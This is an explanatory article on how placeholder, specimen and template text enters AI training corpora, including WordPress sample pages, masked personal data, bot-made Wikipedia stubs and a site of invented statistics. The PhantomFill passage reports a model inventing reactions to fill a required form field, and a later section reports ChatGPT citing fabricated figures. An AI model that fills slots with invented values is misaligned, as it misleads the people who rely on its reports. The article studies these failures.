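# Placeholder and template text in AI training data

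## What placeholder and template text is, and how it passes for fact

Placeholder text fills a space until real content replaces it. The best-known example is "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin in unfinished page designs, and another is "[Your Name]" at the foot of a sample letter. A template is fixed wording that people or programs reuse across many texts, with gaps, called slots, for the parts that vary, such as names, dates and numbers. Designers, clerks and programmers have good reasons to write both, and both are common on the web, where developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect much of the text that their models learn from. This raises the question of what a model learns from a page that looks like a statement of fact but contains no fact.

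People mistook sample text for real information long before anyone trained a language model. In 1938 the E. H. Ferree company of Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in its wallets to show that a real card would fit. The number on it, 078-05-1120, belonged to Hilda Schrader Whitcher, the secretary of a company executive. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth* describes the sample as half the size of a real card, printed all in red, with the word "specimen" across its face. Many buyers adopted the number anyway. Use peaked in 1943, when 5,755 people were using it, and in total over 40,000 people reported it as their own. The agency voided the number and publicised the mistake, but 12 people were still using it in 1977.

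*Purse Numbers Pose Problem*, a May 1962 article in the Social Security Administration's staff magazine, gives a different count of 29,526 "reportings" between 1939 and 1948. That is hard to reconcile with 40,000 people unless a great many picked up the number later, though either figure means thousands of users. The article also says that there were at least a dozen such numbers, and that wallet makers, card-holder firms and insurance companies had put false numbers into circulation. The Social Security Board itself published a made-up number, 219-09-9999, on a card pictured in its 1940 pamphlet. Years later a woman in Provo, Utah, complained that her employer would not accept it. She told an official that she used it because she "had needed a number, and that was as good as any."

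These numbers did limited damage inside the agency because it kept a record of every account. It held earnings reported under a specimen number in suspense until staff could credit them to a real one. Academic publishing had no check as strict, so an invented reference spread much further.

The academic publisher Elsevier used this example to show authors how to format a reference: Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article", in volume 163 of a *Journal of Science Communications*. No such article exists. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 citations of it in Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, most of them in Elsevier's Procedia series. A convincing explanation is that conference organisers gave authors a template for the whole paper, with the Van der Geer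 entry as a model reference, and some authors replaced everything except that entry. Fewer than 0.5% of some 85,000 Procedia papers contained it.

Some authors cited the phantom article in support of a claim, which is harder to explain than a forgotten entry at the end of a paper. Harzing and Kroonenberg checked the most-cited papers on their list, and of the 12 they could open, eight cited the phantom article for a specific claim that had nothing to do with scientific writing. They suspect that numbered citations hide the mismatch from authors and editors, and that a software bug may contribute, but they did not establish this. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, counted more than 500 citations and found the same misuse in eight of 11 recent journal articles. Google Scholar, which indexes more loosely, showed 1,180 citations by November 2020, according to a reading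 blog at Rutgers University (2020).

### Four kinds of text

Meaningless filler is the least harmful kind of placeholder text because it contains no claims, so nobody learns a false fact from it. Typesetters have used "lorem ipsum", a mangled passage of Cicero, since the 1960s to show a layout without distracting readers with meaningful words. A row of "asdf" in a test field serves the same purpose.

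A specimen record is a realistic but invented entry that shows or tests a format. Examples include the Van der Geer reference and a sample customer in a software manual, with a name, a street and a telephone number. The Whitcher card was an unusual specimen because the number on it was real. A specimen has to be realistic because a sample reference that looked wrong would teach authors the wrong format.

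Templated pages are harder to judge, because their slots may hold anything. In August 2023 the *Columbus Dispatch*, an Ohio newspaper, ran a soccer report that gave both schools' names and the score, 2-1, but had the labels WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT where the teams' mascots belonged, according to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*. An automated service called LedeAI produced the report. The *Dispatch* and other Gannett papers had published dozens of such recaps from box-score data within days, according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023). People on social media mocked the article for its unfilled slots. If the mascots had been filled in, the same sentence would have looked like any other match report, and it would presumably have been true.

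Template text can be true or false, because a filled slot may hold a correct value, a wrong one, or a default. A default is the value a program writes when nobody has supplied one, such as 1 January for an unknown birthday. On the finished page, it looks exactly like an entry that someone checked.

Boilerplate is the repeated text around a page's main content, such as menus, cookie notices and credits. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, offers a plain-text version of its pages, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, rejects that version because it "carries boilerplate and menu residue" and extracts the main text from the raw pages instead. Boilerplate is mostly clutter, but some of it makes claims, and a credit line that is correct under one article becomes false when it is attached to another.

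Specimen records and filled templates are the kinds that pass for fact once their context is gone. An unfilled slot is obvious, at least to a human reader. People can also miss the context when it is still there. The wallet card's size, its colour and one printed word all served as warnings, but thousands of people who could see all three still copied the number.

### From web page to language model

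A training corpus is the collection of text from which a model learns. For most large models, the bulk of that text comes from a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl collected 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. Developers then filter the pages. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, they extracted the text from 104 Common Crawl collections and filtered out repetitive pages, spam and languages other than English, which cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. They then removed duplicates.

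Text extraction keeps the words on a page but discards most of the layout. A sample invoice in a grey box under the heading "Example" may end up in the data as a plain invoice, with the heading several lines away or missing. Later steps remove pages based on how they are written or how often they recur. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true, and a corpus of this size has no equivalent of the Social Security Administration's register to check against.

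The model then learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If it gave the actual next token the probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. Training adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average penalty. Pretraining is the first, broad round of training on a large corpus. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set, such as good answers to questions.

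The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text carries no true or false labels, and that the model "sees only positive examples of fluent language." A specimen address therefore counts as much as a real one of the same length, and a specimen repeated on a thousand pages counts for more than the real address given on one.

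A hallucination is fluent model output that neither the input nor the facts support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday as day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". The real date is in autumn. The 1 January answer could be a guess like the other two. It resembles a database default, but nobody traced it to one.

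Synthetic data is training data that a model or another program writes, and its makers often use placeholders on purpose. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), a language model is instructed to write German hospital discharge letters using coded placeholders instead of names, dates and numbers. A second program then replaces each placeholder with a value. This design is sensible because the researchers know what went into every slot. The letters also read like patient records, and anyone who found one without a label marking it as synthetic would have little reason to doubt it.

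### Two different harms

Training on such text could go wrong in two ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A model may memorise a particular false value, or it may learn to fill every slot whether or not it has the value. In the second case it would produce an empty record, which has the full form of a record but values with no source. The story of the woman in Provo illustrates a different problem depending on the account. In the 1962 account, she needed a number and used one that was to hand, which is slot-filling. In the agency's later retelling, she believed the false number was hers and produced the pamphlet to prove it.

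A memorised value tends to come back the same each time, and someone with access to the corpus can search for it and delete it. An invented value may change from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's birthday did, and the corpus may contain no page that links it to the person. Deleting false entries would do little to stop a model from inventing values if correct entries teach the habit equally well. Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction between errors that a model copies from its data and guesses at arbitrary facts. They prove that a model that fits its training text well will make such guesses after pretraining, even if that text is free of errors.

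The clearest case of a memorised falsehood is the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy", which began as a scanning error rather than a placeholder. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. It probably entered newer papers through a mistranslation from Farsi, in which "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 snippets of the original papers, it consistently completed them with the nonsense term. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. The researchers compared what they knew of each model's training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. This evidence is good but not experimental, since nobody trained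 a model without the phrase to see whether the error went away.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested hallucination in 14 models. When asked to solve programming problems, some models imported software packages that do not exist, including `your_module`, `yourapp` and `my_class`. Tutorial writers use names like these as placeholders for the reader to replace. For eight models, the researchers searched training corpora for the nonexistent packages and found between 38% and 72% of them, depending on the model. Only one of the eight had public training data, so for the others they searched a corpus that the model might have learned from. The lists were also short (21 of 29 names for the model with the highest share), and many of the names they found came from ordinary code, where they referred to a programmer's own local files. The placeholder names are consistent with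 copying from training data, but a model could also invent `your_module` without having seen it.

The clearest demonstration of the slot-filling habit comes from a controlled experiment on a small model. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained the model on biographies of invented people. A program generated the biographies from sentence templates with slots for birthplace, employer and four other attributes. The biographies never contradicted one another, so the model had no errors to copy. As soon as it began to recall the people in its training set, it also began to give confident wrong values for people who were not in it, though it was less confident about them than about the people it had learned. Because all the training text came from templates, the experiment cannot separate the effect of templates from the effect of learning facts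 of any kind.

Large commercial models do this too, and how often they do it depends heavily on the answer format. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answering in prose, invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When it had to complete a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented one in all 40. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer, it chose that every time. GPT-5.5 was therefore able to abstain, meaning to leave a value blank or say that it is unknown, but didn't when the form had no option for doing so.

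Usman varied the answer format but not the training data, so the result does not show where the habit came from. He attributes it to developers training models to follow a format as a strict rule but to abstain only as a preference, so that models follow the format when the two conflict. If he is right, a model could acquire the habit without any template pages in its pretraining data.

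## How mock records and specimen values get into scraped data

Most sample text enters training corpora unintentionally. Website software publishes some of it automatically, programmers write more to explain and test their code, and crawlers copy both. People who build corpora also add placeholders when they remove personal data.

### Default pages

WordPress is a free program for running websites. When someone installs it, the function *wp_install_defaults()*, reproduced on WP Kama, adds a first page to the new site. The page explains that it is an example and that most people start with an "About" page, then gives two samples. One is a personal introduction by "a bike messenger by day, aspiring actor by night" who lives in Los Angeles and has a dog named Jack. The other is a company history that begins "The XYZ Doohickey Company was founded in 1971" and describes a business in Gotham City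 with over 2,000 employees. The page ends by telling the new user to delete it.

Some site owners leave the default *Sample Page* in place. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, hosts a site with the page intact. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, someone partly edited the page, which now introduces a miner from Kalgoorlie with a dog named Red but still mentions the Doohickey Company.

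An English reader can tell from "Doohickey" and "Gotham City" that the history is a joke, but translations can lose these clues. The version on a site run by TÜBİTAK, Turkey's scientific research council, keeps the "XYZ company" in Gotham City but drops "Doohickey". On the site of Acronum, where the courier lives in Berlin, Gotham City has become "a small city". The remaining text describes a firm that dates from 1971, employs over 2,000 people and supplies high-quality products. Only the letters XYZ make the paragraph look invented, and it appears on the website of a real firm with its own history.

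A request to rethink WordPress's default content has been in its public tracker for at least five years. One proposed rewrite would replace the sample page's bike messenger with a world traveller who works remotely and loves good food. That would make the specimen harder to spot, since many real bloggers describe themselves that way. Every installation still comes with a sample page, post and comment, according to Noiz's *How to Remove Sample Posts, Pages and Comments From WordPress*, which the hosting company checked against version 7.0.2 in July 2026.

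Themes, which are ready-made site designs, also come with sample content, because buyers want to see what a full page looks like. Themes Harbor's *Child page with your mission*, a mission page in a public demo, consists of an explanation of dummy text followed by praise for WordPress. Designers also use test pages to check how a theme displays headings, quotations and tables. SCG Foundation's *Sample Page*, a test page that is live on the foundation's website, has a table of invented employees and their salaries, starting with John Doe at $1 and Jane Doe at $100K.

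A crawler that visits such a site saves the raw page, with its address and the date, in an archive file. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built its FineWeb corpus from 96 of Common Crawl's collections. Like the makers of MoganBert-TR, it extracted the main text from the raw pages. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the finished corpus stores the text of each page in one field and the address in another. Someone filtering the corpus can therefore look for addresses that end in "sample-page", but a model trained only on the text field does not receive them.

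The WordPress page at least has its label in the text, so the label should survive extraction, but it may not survive the removal of duplicates. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe building *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, and deleting any paragraph that exactly repeats one already seen. That rule would delete the CSIRO page's standard opening, which says that the page is an example, and keep the paragraph about the miner, because no other site has it.

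Stock text from website software gets into published corpora. A row in Hugging Face's *fineweb 10k*, a sample of FineWeb, includes "It seems we can't find what you're looking for", which looks like WordPress's standard message for a failed search. In Hugging Face's *Ultra FineWeb*, a corpus filtered for quality, a page that asks what superelevation means on a railway continues with the text of a password-reset form. Neither row contains the Doohickey Company, so its presence in a particular corpus is likely but unconfirmed.

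### Documentation and test code

Programmers have to invent records for programming interface manuals, which must show what a request and a reply look like, and for tests, which need input to run on. They publish the manuals and tests alongside the working code, often on GitHub, and corpus builders collect all of it.

Programs that search code for leaked passwords keep reporting placeholder text by mistake, which gives some idea of how often it looks real. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), one scanner run over 292,527 lines from four open-source projects reported ten secrets, all false alarms. Six were the same database address from the documentation, with "username" and "password" in place of real login details, and three were passwords in doctests, which are worked examples that double as tests. Four projects, mostly in Python, are too few to establish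 a general rate, but *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found other scanners reporting "testkey", "sampletoken" and the opening line of an encryption key with no key after it.

Some invented values are easy to recognise because an authority has set them aside. Internet standards reserve example.com for documentation, so nobody can register it. North American telephone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are reserved for fiction, and Amazon's manuals print a sample access key that ends in the word EXAMPLE. A program can check any string against a list of these values without reading the text around it.

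Most writers make up their own values, which no list covers. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) discusses a configuration file that set the password for Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs, to "airflow". The human annotators labelled it sensitive as a precaution, while the model labelled it harmless. The paper leans towards the model's label because "airflow" is a common default in sample configurations. Both labels are defensible, since a default password still works on any server whose owner never changed it.

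Example keys can be even harder to recognize. *Argus* (2025), which describes a system for detecting leaked secrets, notes that some have every feature of a genuine key, and only the accompanying explanation shows that they are teaching examples. Without such an explanation, neither these keys nor a sample customer with an ordinary name and a plausible street can be identified as examples from their contents alone.

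The best count of specimen data in code comes from *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an open model for writing programs. For the paper, 1,399 paid crowd-workers marked personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each, in 31 programming languages. For names, email addresses and usernames, they also recorded whether the item was an example, part of a licence header (where authors name themselves on purpose) or neither.

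| Type of data | Example | Licence header | Neither | Share that were examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,407 | 3,141 | 5,470 | 14% |
| Names | 318 | 3,105 | 2,477 | 5% |
| Usernames | 328 | 503 | 780 | 20% |

These shares do not apply to code in general, because Li and colleagues picked 7,100 of the files after software had flagged a possible key, email address or network address in them. The workers also did not separate example passwords and keys from real ones, which secret scanners have trouble telling apart.

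Li and colleagues saw no need to remove examples, which are nobody's personal data. They then trained a detector on the workers' labels, which marked examples separately. The detector found names and email addresses reliably but was poor at telling examples from real ones, so they merged the categories. An invented name in a tutorial could therefore receive the same mask as a real developer's name before the model was trained on the text.

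Li and colleagues also left out most file names. A record in a file called `test_customers.json` is probably invented, but often nothing else in the file shows this. The team put the file name and the repository name in front of the code independently, each with a probability of 0.2, so that the model would learn to work without them. A file therefore reached the model without its own name 80% of the time, and without either name 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

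They also filtered JSON, a common format for structured records, keeping only files of 50 to 5,000 characters that were more than half letters. This removed about 98% of the volume, and they then gave the remaining files less weight. They wanted the model to learn the format without wasting computing power on memorising the data. This is sensible for a coding assistant, but a single specimen customer record fits within 5,000 characters much more easily than a company's real customer list, so the rule probably raised the share of invented records among the remaining files.

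### Placeholders that corpus makers add

Corpus makers remove personal data because models can memorise it and repeat it to strangers. Deleting an email address would leave a gap in the sentence, so they usually replace it with other text. FineWeb, Dolma and StarCoder each do this differently.

| Corpus | Email addresses | Network (IP) addresses | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | email@example.com or firstname.lastname@example.org | One of six randomly generated public addresses | Phone numbers stay as they are |
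| Dolma (web pages) | EMAIL_ADDRESS between triple bars | IP_ADDRESS between triple bars | PHONE_NUMBER between triple bars |
| StarCoder (code) | EMAIL in angle brackets | One of five invented private addresses | NAME, KEY and PASSWORD in angle brackets |

Dolma's masks are unmistakable because no web author writes that way. FineWeb's replacements look natural, so a reserved address is no longer good evidence that the writer was giving an example. In FineWeb, email@example.com may come from a tutorial, or it may have replaced a working address on a plumber's contact page. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that StarCoder's predecessor used similar replacements, with five random characters in front of @example.com.

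For FineWeb, Hugging Face chose six placeholder network addresses that did not respond when its engineers tried to contact them. But they are ordinary public addresses, so a real machine could later respond at any of them. The company left phone numbers unchanged because its search patterns matched too many other strings of digits.

These choices spread to other models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, whose makers also mask email and public network addresses. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reuses StarCoder's detector and its method for online discussions, replacing each participant's username with a label such as "username_1" so that a reader can still follow who is speaking.

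Masks are rare in web text. Soldaini and colleagues masked items in 0.02% of Dolma's web documents, or roughly 750,000 of 3.7 billion, and removed another 0.001% because they contained six or more such items. They trained small models to compare masking with removal and found no difference in performance, but they tested skills such as question answering, not whether a model writes the masks itself.

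For code, Dolma excludes every file in which the scanner detect-secrets found a match. Li and colleagues had tested this scanner on keys and found that fewer than 4% of its hits were correct. The rule has therefore presumably removed many files whose only "secret" was a sample key or a harmless string.

Hospital notes contain far more masks than web pages do. MIMIC-III is a research database from a Boston hospital with about two million notes on intensive-care patients. Its makers replaced names, dates and other identifying details with tags, such as "Doctor Last Name" between brackets and asterisks. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, has a run of underscores instead, as *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) explains. *Towards the Creation of a Large Corpus of Synthetically-Identified Clinical Notes* (2018) counted over 12.5 million masked items in the nearly 500 million tokens of MIMIC-III,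 or about one for every 40 tokens.

Researchers who train models on these notes handle the blanks in different ways. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* gave each kind of tag its own token, which cut 65 million of the text's 2.4 billion tokens and made little difference to performance on a test task. *CURA* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' risks, removes long runs of underscores. The 2018 paper proposed filling the blanks with invented values, so that a patient tag might become "Mary Smith" and a hospital tag the name of a hospital. It chose first names and surnames according to how common they are, but did not yet keep a patient's name the same throughout. Filling the blanks makes the notes read better, but it also replaces millions of obvious gaps with invented values that aren't labeled as such.

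In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps in text, on MIMIC-III notes with their masks and another on the same notes with invented values in place of the masks. They then gave both copies passages from the notes with the masked positions left blank. Where a doctor's name belonged, the copy trained on masks wrote an asterisk, and the other wrote "Jones". For an admission date, the first produced "[ - 8 - 00" and the second "2011 - 9 - 9". The brackets and asterisks are pieces of MIMIC-III's masks, and Landes and colleagues report that it took "little effort" to get them.

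This is good evidence that a model can learn to reproduce masks, because the two copies started out identical and read the same notes apart from the masked positions. But the test is narrow. The paper prints only six passages, the output contains fragments of tags, and the version of RoBERTa tested has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The test also required both copies to write something in every gap. The asterisk is the safer answer because a reader can see that a name is missing, whereas "Dr. Jones" could be mistaken for a real name.

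It is unclear whether large general-purpose models pick up masks in the same way. This would be hard to determine for FineWeb in particular, because a model that writes email@example.com could have learned it from ordinary tutorials rather than from the masks.

A model can also copy masks from its input, even if it was never trained on them. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that looks up old support tickets and passes them to a language model to use in its answer. The developers replaced usernames, project codes and similar details in the tickets with labelled placeholders. The answers improved because the model began writing instructions with slots for the user to fill, instead of copying an earlier client's details. But the masking program also misidentified two common Romanian words as usernames and masked them throughout the collection, damaging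 about 3,000 passages. The developers noticed after eleven days.

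## Stub pages made by programs

A program can fill a website with many different pages by writing each one from a row of a database. The result is usually a stub page, a very short article with little in it beyond the values in the row. Programs wrote most of the articles in several editions of Wikipedia. Developers tend to trust Wikipedia more than the rest of the web, and *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) notes that they often use it as their example of good text when they filter other pages.

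### From a database row to an article

Someone who wants an article on every village in a country can start with a census table or a gazetteer, which is a list of places with their locations and types. They write a template with a slot for each column they want to use. A program then fills in the template for each row and saves the result as a page. The program must also have a rule for missing values, such as dropping a clause or writing a stock phrase.

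The English Wikipedia stubs *Abadabad* and *Bonkuy-e Dangzalu*, both about places in Iran, are worded so similarly that the rows of data behind them are easy to reconstruct.

| Slot | Abadabad | Bonkuy-e Dangzalu |
|---|---|---|
| Type of place | village | village |
| Rural district | Qeshlaq-e Shomali | Aviz |
| County | Parsabad | Farashband |
| Province | Ardabil | Fars |
| Population in 2006 | 152 | blank |
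| Families in 2006 | 27 | blank |

Each article opens with the name in Persian and Roman letters, then identifies the place as a village and lists the districts it lies in. The Abadabad article ends with a population of 152 people in 27 families. The Bonkuy-e Dangzalu article ends by stating that at the 2006 census "its existence was noted, but its population was not reported."

The stock phrase works fairly well for a missing population, since it doesn't include a made-up number. The word "village" is more doubtful, because Iran's census counts rural places in units called abadi, which can be villages, farms, factories or pumps. If a template calls every abadi a village, every page includes a claim that isn't in the census.

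An editor later proposed deleting the Bonkuy-e Dangzalu article as a "Mass-created Iran geostub with zero people" (a geostub is a stub about a place). It was not among the roughly 5,500 similar articles deleted in an earlier purge. "Zero people" is also an interpretation of a blank cell, which can mean that nobody lived there, or that the census office withheld the figure or never collected it. The proposal was still reasonable, because one census row is not enough evidence for an encyclopedia article to describe a place with no recorded residents as a village. It is unclear whether the stub's creator used a script or pasted the values in by hand, but the text would be the same.

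American place names caused similar trouble. The Geographic Names Information System, the federal government's database of place names, has a category called "populated place" that includes old railway sidings and other names copied from maps. Wikipedia editors turned many of these entries into stubs about "unincorporated communities", some of which had never been communities. Editors now generally accept the database for names and coordinates, but not as proof that a settlement exists.

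A reader who sees only one such stub is unlikely to notice the error, because the sentence is grammatical, has an official source, and is correct in thousands of other articles. The error becomes clear when someone looks at the whole batch and finds thousands of villages with no inhabitants.

### Wikipedias written mostly by bots

Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish Wikipedia editor Sverker Johansson, has probably written more Wikipedia articles than any other author. It writes short articles from data, without using a language model, and most are about species or geographical features such as rivers and mountains. By 2014 it had produced 2.7 million articles, at about 10,000 a day, and by January 2019 the total was 9.5 million. Most of these are in Cebuano, which about 20 million people in the Philippines speak.

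In November 2026 the Cebuano Wikipedia had 6,116,266 articles, more than any edition except the English one, and 245 active users. Programs created nearly all the articles. The edition in Waray, another Philippine language, had about 1,267,000 articles and 80 active users in October 2026. That is roughly 25,000 articles for each active Cebuano user and 16,000 for each Waray user, so the volunteers can check only a tiny fraction of them. People have found grammatical or factual errors in many Cebuano articles. Johansson, who is not fluent in Cebuano, chose it because his wife is a native speaker.

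Defenders of these articles reply that the alternative is usually no article. The Cebuano community has described its Wikipedia as the only online encyclopedia in the language, and a 2018 proposal to delete everything and start again got little support. Johansson has argued that human volunteers are mostly young white men who write about their own interests. A program that works through a list of species doesn't choose them by interest, although it misses any species the list omits. Correct stubs can also be useful in English. Abadabad's population, for example, comes from a spreadsheet published by Iran's statistical office, where few English readers would have found it.

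This is a good argument for keeping a correct stub, but a weaker one for an edition that consists almost entirely of stubs, because Cebuano speakers don't seem to use the Cebuano Wikipedia much. Around 2021, only about 11% of its page views came from the Philippines, compared with 30% from China and 22% from the United States. The English Wikipedia received 90% of Wikipedia views from the Philippines. The Swedish Wikipedia's editors also changed their minds about creating articles in bulk, and Lsjbot no longer writes new articles there.

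A language model trains on whatever text its developers leave in the corpus, including pages that human readers can ignore, such as mass-produced stubs about beetles. For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few public sources of text.

### What stubs do to models trained on them

Tatariya and colleagues cleaned every non-English Wikipedia with steps that developers normally apply only to web pages. They removed text in the wrong script, then exact copies of articles, then near-duplicates. This removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, because the discarded articles tended to be short.

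Some of the removed pages had almost no content. The Yoruba edition lost nearly 60% of its 33,819 articles as exact copies, and many of these contained only the word for "Reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places had the same one-sentence text, which locates "this town" in the Zabzugu area. Each town's name appears only in the page title, so a corpus that kept the body text without titles would contain 48 copies of a sentence that doesn't identify the town.

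Most of the loss came from removing near-duplicates, which included 80% of the Cebuano articles, 58% of the Vietnamese and 47% of the Swedish. Removing near-duplicates can also remove correct figures. In Pangasinan, another Philippine language, the articles on the country's regions share all their wording but give a different population and area for each region.

Tatariya and colleagues tested whether the discarded text had been useful by training pairs of small models in 50 languages, one on the full edition and one on the cleaned edition. Each model had about 10 million parameters and was tested on sorting sentences by topic. In most languages the two scores differed by less than 0.05, although the model for the cleaned edition was trained on less text. The Cebuano model improved by 12% after cleaning. The Acehnese model got worse by 0.12, probably because that edition started with only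 13,000 articles and lost more than half of them.

They also trained models on a random selection of articles equal in total size to the cleaned edition. These models scored substantially lower on average, especially in the languages that had lost the most text. This control shows that the cleaning had removed the less useful articles, and that a smaller corpus was not better in itself.

Cleaning helped more in adapting XLM-R, a larger existing model, to languages it had not seen. Even Acehnese gained 0.08 on topic sorting, and all but one of the adapted models did better on a reading test with the cleaned text. Cleaning made little difference in a third experiment, with models of about 100 million parameters trained on 100 languages at once, and it slightly lowered most scores on a test of logical inference.

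There is good evidence that mass-made stubs add little to a corpus, but the evidence that they do damage is mixed. None of the models in these experiments generates text, so the experiments cannot show whether a model trained on stubs repeats their errors or learns to fill in template slots when it doesn't know the values.

A database can also spread errors other than stubs through Wikipedia data. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited multilingual datasets, including WikiMatrix, a collection of translated sentences from Wikipedia in 86 languages. Tatariya and colleagues recount that the audit found outdated or wrong language codes in WikiMatrix, and each such code mislabels every sentence filed under it.

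### The Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia

In the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, the mass-produced articles appear under the names of human users. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) found that two registered users had created 95.6% of the edition's 1.6 million articles, and one of them had created 1,436,430. The two used simple templates and Google Translate to turn English articles into Arabic without checking the results. Both were administrators of the edition until May 2020, when Wikipedia's global administrators revoked their rights for abuse.

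Wikipedia's records therefore list almost every article in this edition as the work of a human, so a developer who excluded articles created by bot accounts would remove almost none of them. Many of the articles are also very short. Alshahrani and colleagues report that 46% have fewer than 50 words, but their table implies about 55%, since 736,158 of 1,621,745 articles remained after their software dropped the short ones.

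The group had already tested how such text affects a model. In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of gap-filling model on different Arabic editions. They then gave each model 160 sentences about the capitals, currencies, nationalities and continents of 20 Arab states, each with a word missing, such as "The currency of Egypt is the ___". A model passed if the right word was among its ten best guesses.

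| Training text | Articles | Words | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,616,530 | 65.6 million | 8.1% |
| Standard Arabic | 1,197,467 | 258.7 million | 43.1% |
| Standard Arabic without bot articles | 717,678 | 250.4 million | 45.6% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6,426 | 0.7 million | 0% |

Templates are only one possible cause of the large gap between Egyptian and standard Arabic. The standard edition has almost four times as many words, and the test sentences appear to be in standard Arabic, which puts a model trained on dialect at a disadvantage. The Moroccan result shows how much size matters, because people wrote most of that edition and its model still got nothing right.

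Comparing the standard edition with and without its bot articles is fairer, since the language stays the same. Removing the 480,000 bot articles raised the score from 69 correct sentences to 73, or from 72 to 82 when the right word could be anywhere in the top 50. A difference of four sentences could easily be chance. The bot articles averaged about 17 words and made up 40% of the edition's articles but only about 3% of its words, so a large effect would have been surprising. The safest conclusion is that they didn't help on this test.

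The 2024 paper also describes a detector for the template-translated articles. It reached 100% accuracy using the numbers of edits and editors, but this result is partly circular because the researchers had used edit counts and the types of creators and editors to label articles as template-translated. Detectors given only the text were 89% to 99% accurate, which is better evidence that the templates make the wording recognisable.

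Developers still use the Egyptian Wikipedia. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic models, describes using it to prepare examples of translating long documents between Egyptian Arabic, standard Arabic and English. The preference for long documents should exclude the shortest stubs. But if an Egyptian article is Google's translation of an English one, it is a poor guide to how Egyptians write.

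### A website of invented statistics

A gazetteer stub is based on a row of data, even if the row is wrong. In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt built a website called StateGlobe, whose pages were generated from a topic and a country, without any data. Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, a company that serves businesses wanting to appear in chatbots' answers. In *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10*, Yesilyurt (2026) describes combining 300 topics, such as how companies divide their advertising budgets, with 200 countries. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote a page for each pair, with five "key statistics", three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. Yesilyurt prompted it for 2026 projections based on industry trends. The job took under 30 minutes and cost less than $10.

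These pages are empty records formatted as statistical reports. They still spread widely, according to a follow-up that Yesilyurt published on Peec AI's blog in October 2026, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* ("Invented numbers, and ChatGPT cited them"). Over 330 other sites, including Shopify's and DHL's, linked to StateGlobe, and ChatGPT fetched its pages about 72,000 times in 30 days. Google had indexed nearly all of the site within a week, but the pages almost disappeared from its results after two search engine updates.

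Yesilyurt also reports that the invented numbers appeared in an academic paper, a Qatari financial group's investment research and an Indian business publication. He calls this "citation laundering", because "every citation made it look more trustworthy." A number passes from the site to a chatbot's answer, then to a report, and then to whoever cites the report.

This account comes from a vendor, Peec AI, which benefits if companies believe that published statistics attract chatbots. Yesilyurt's post ends with advice on preparing real statistics for language models. Outsiders cannot check his measurements, and he does not identify the academic paper or the financial group. The two accounts also differ, with about 50,000 pages generated in a day for around $50 in the October version and 60,000 for under $10 in the March version. A later batch of 15,000 list articles might explain the higher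 cost but not the lower page count.

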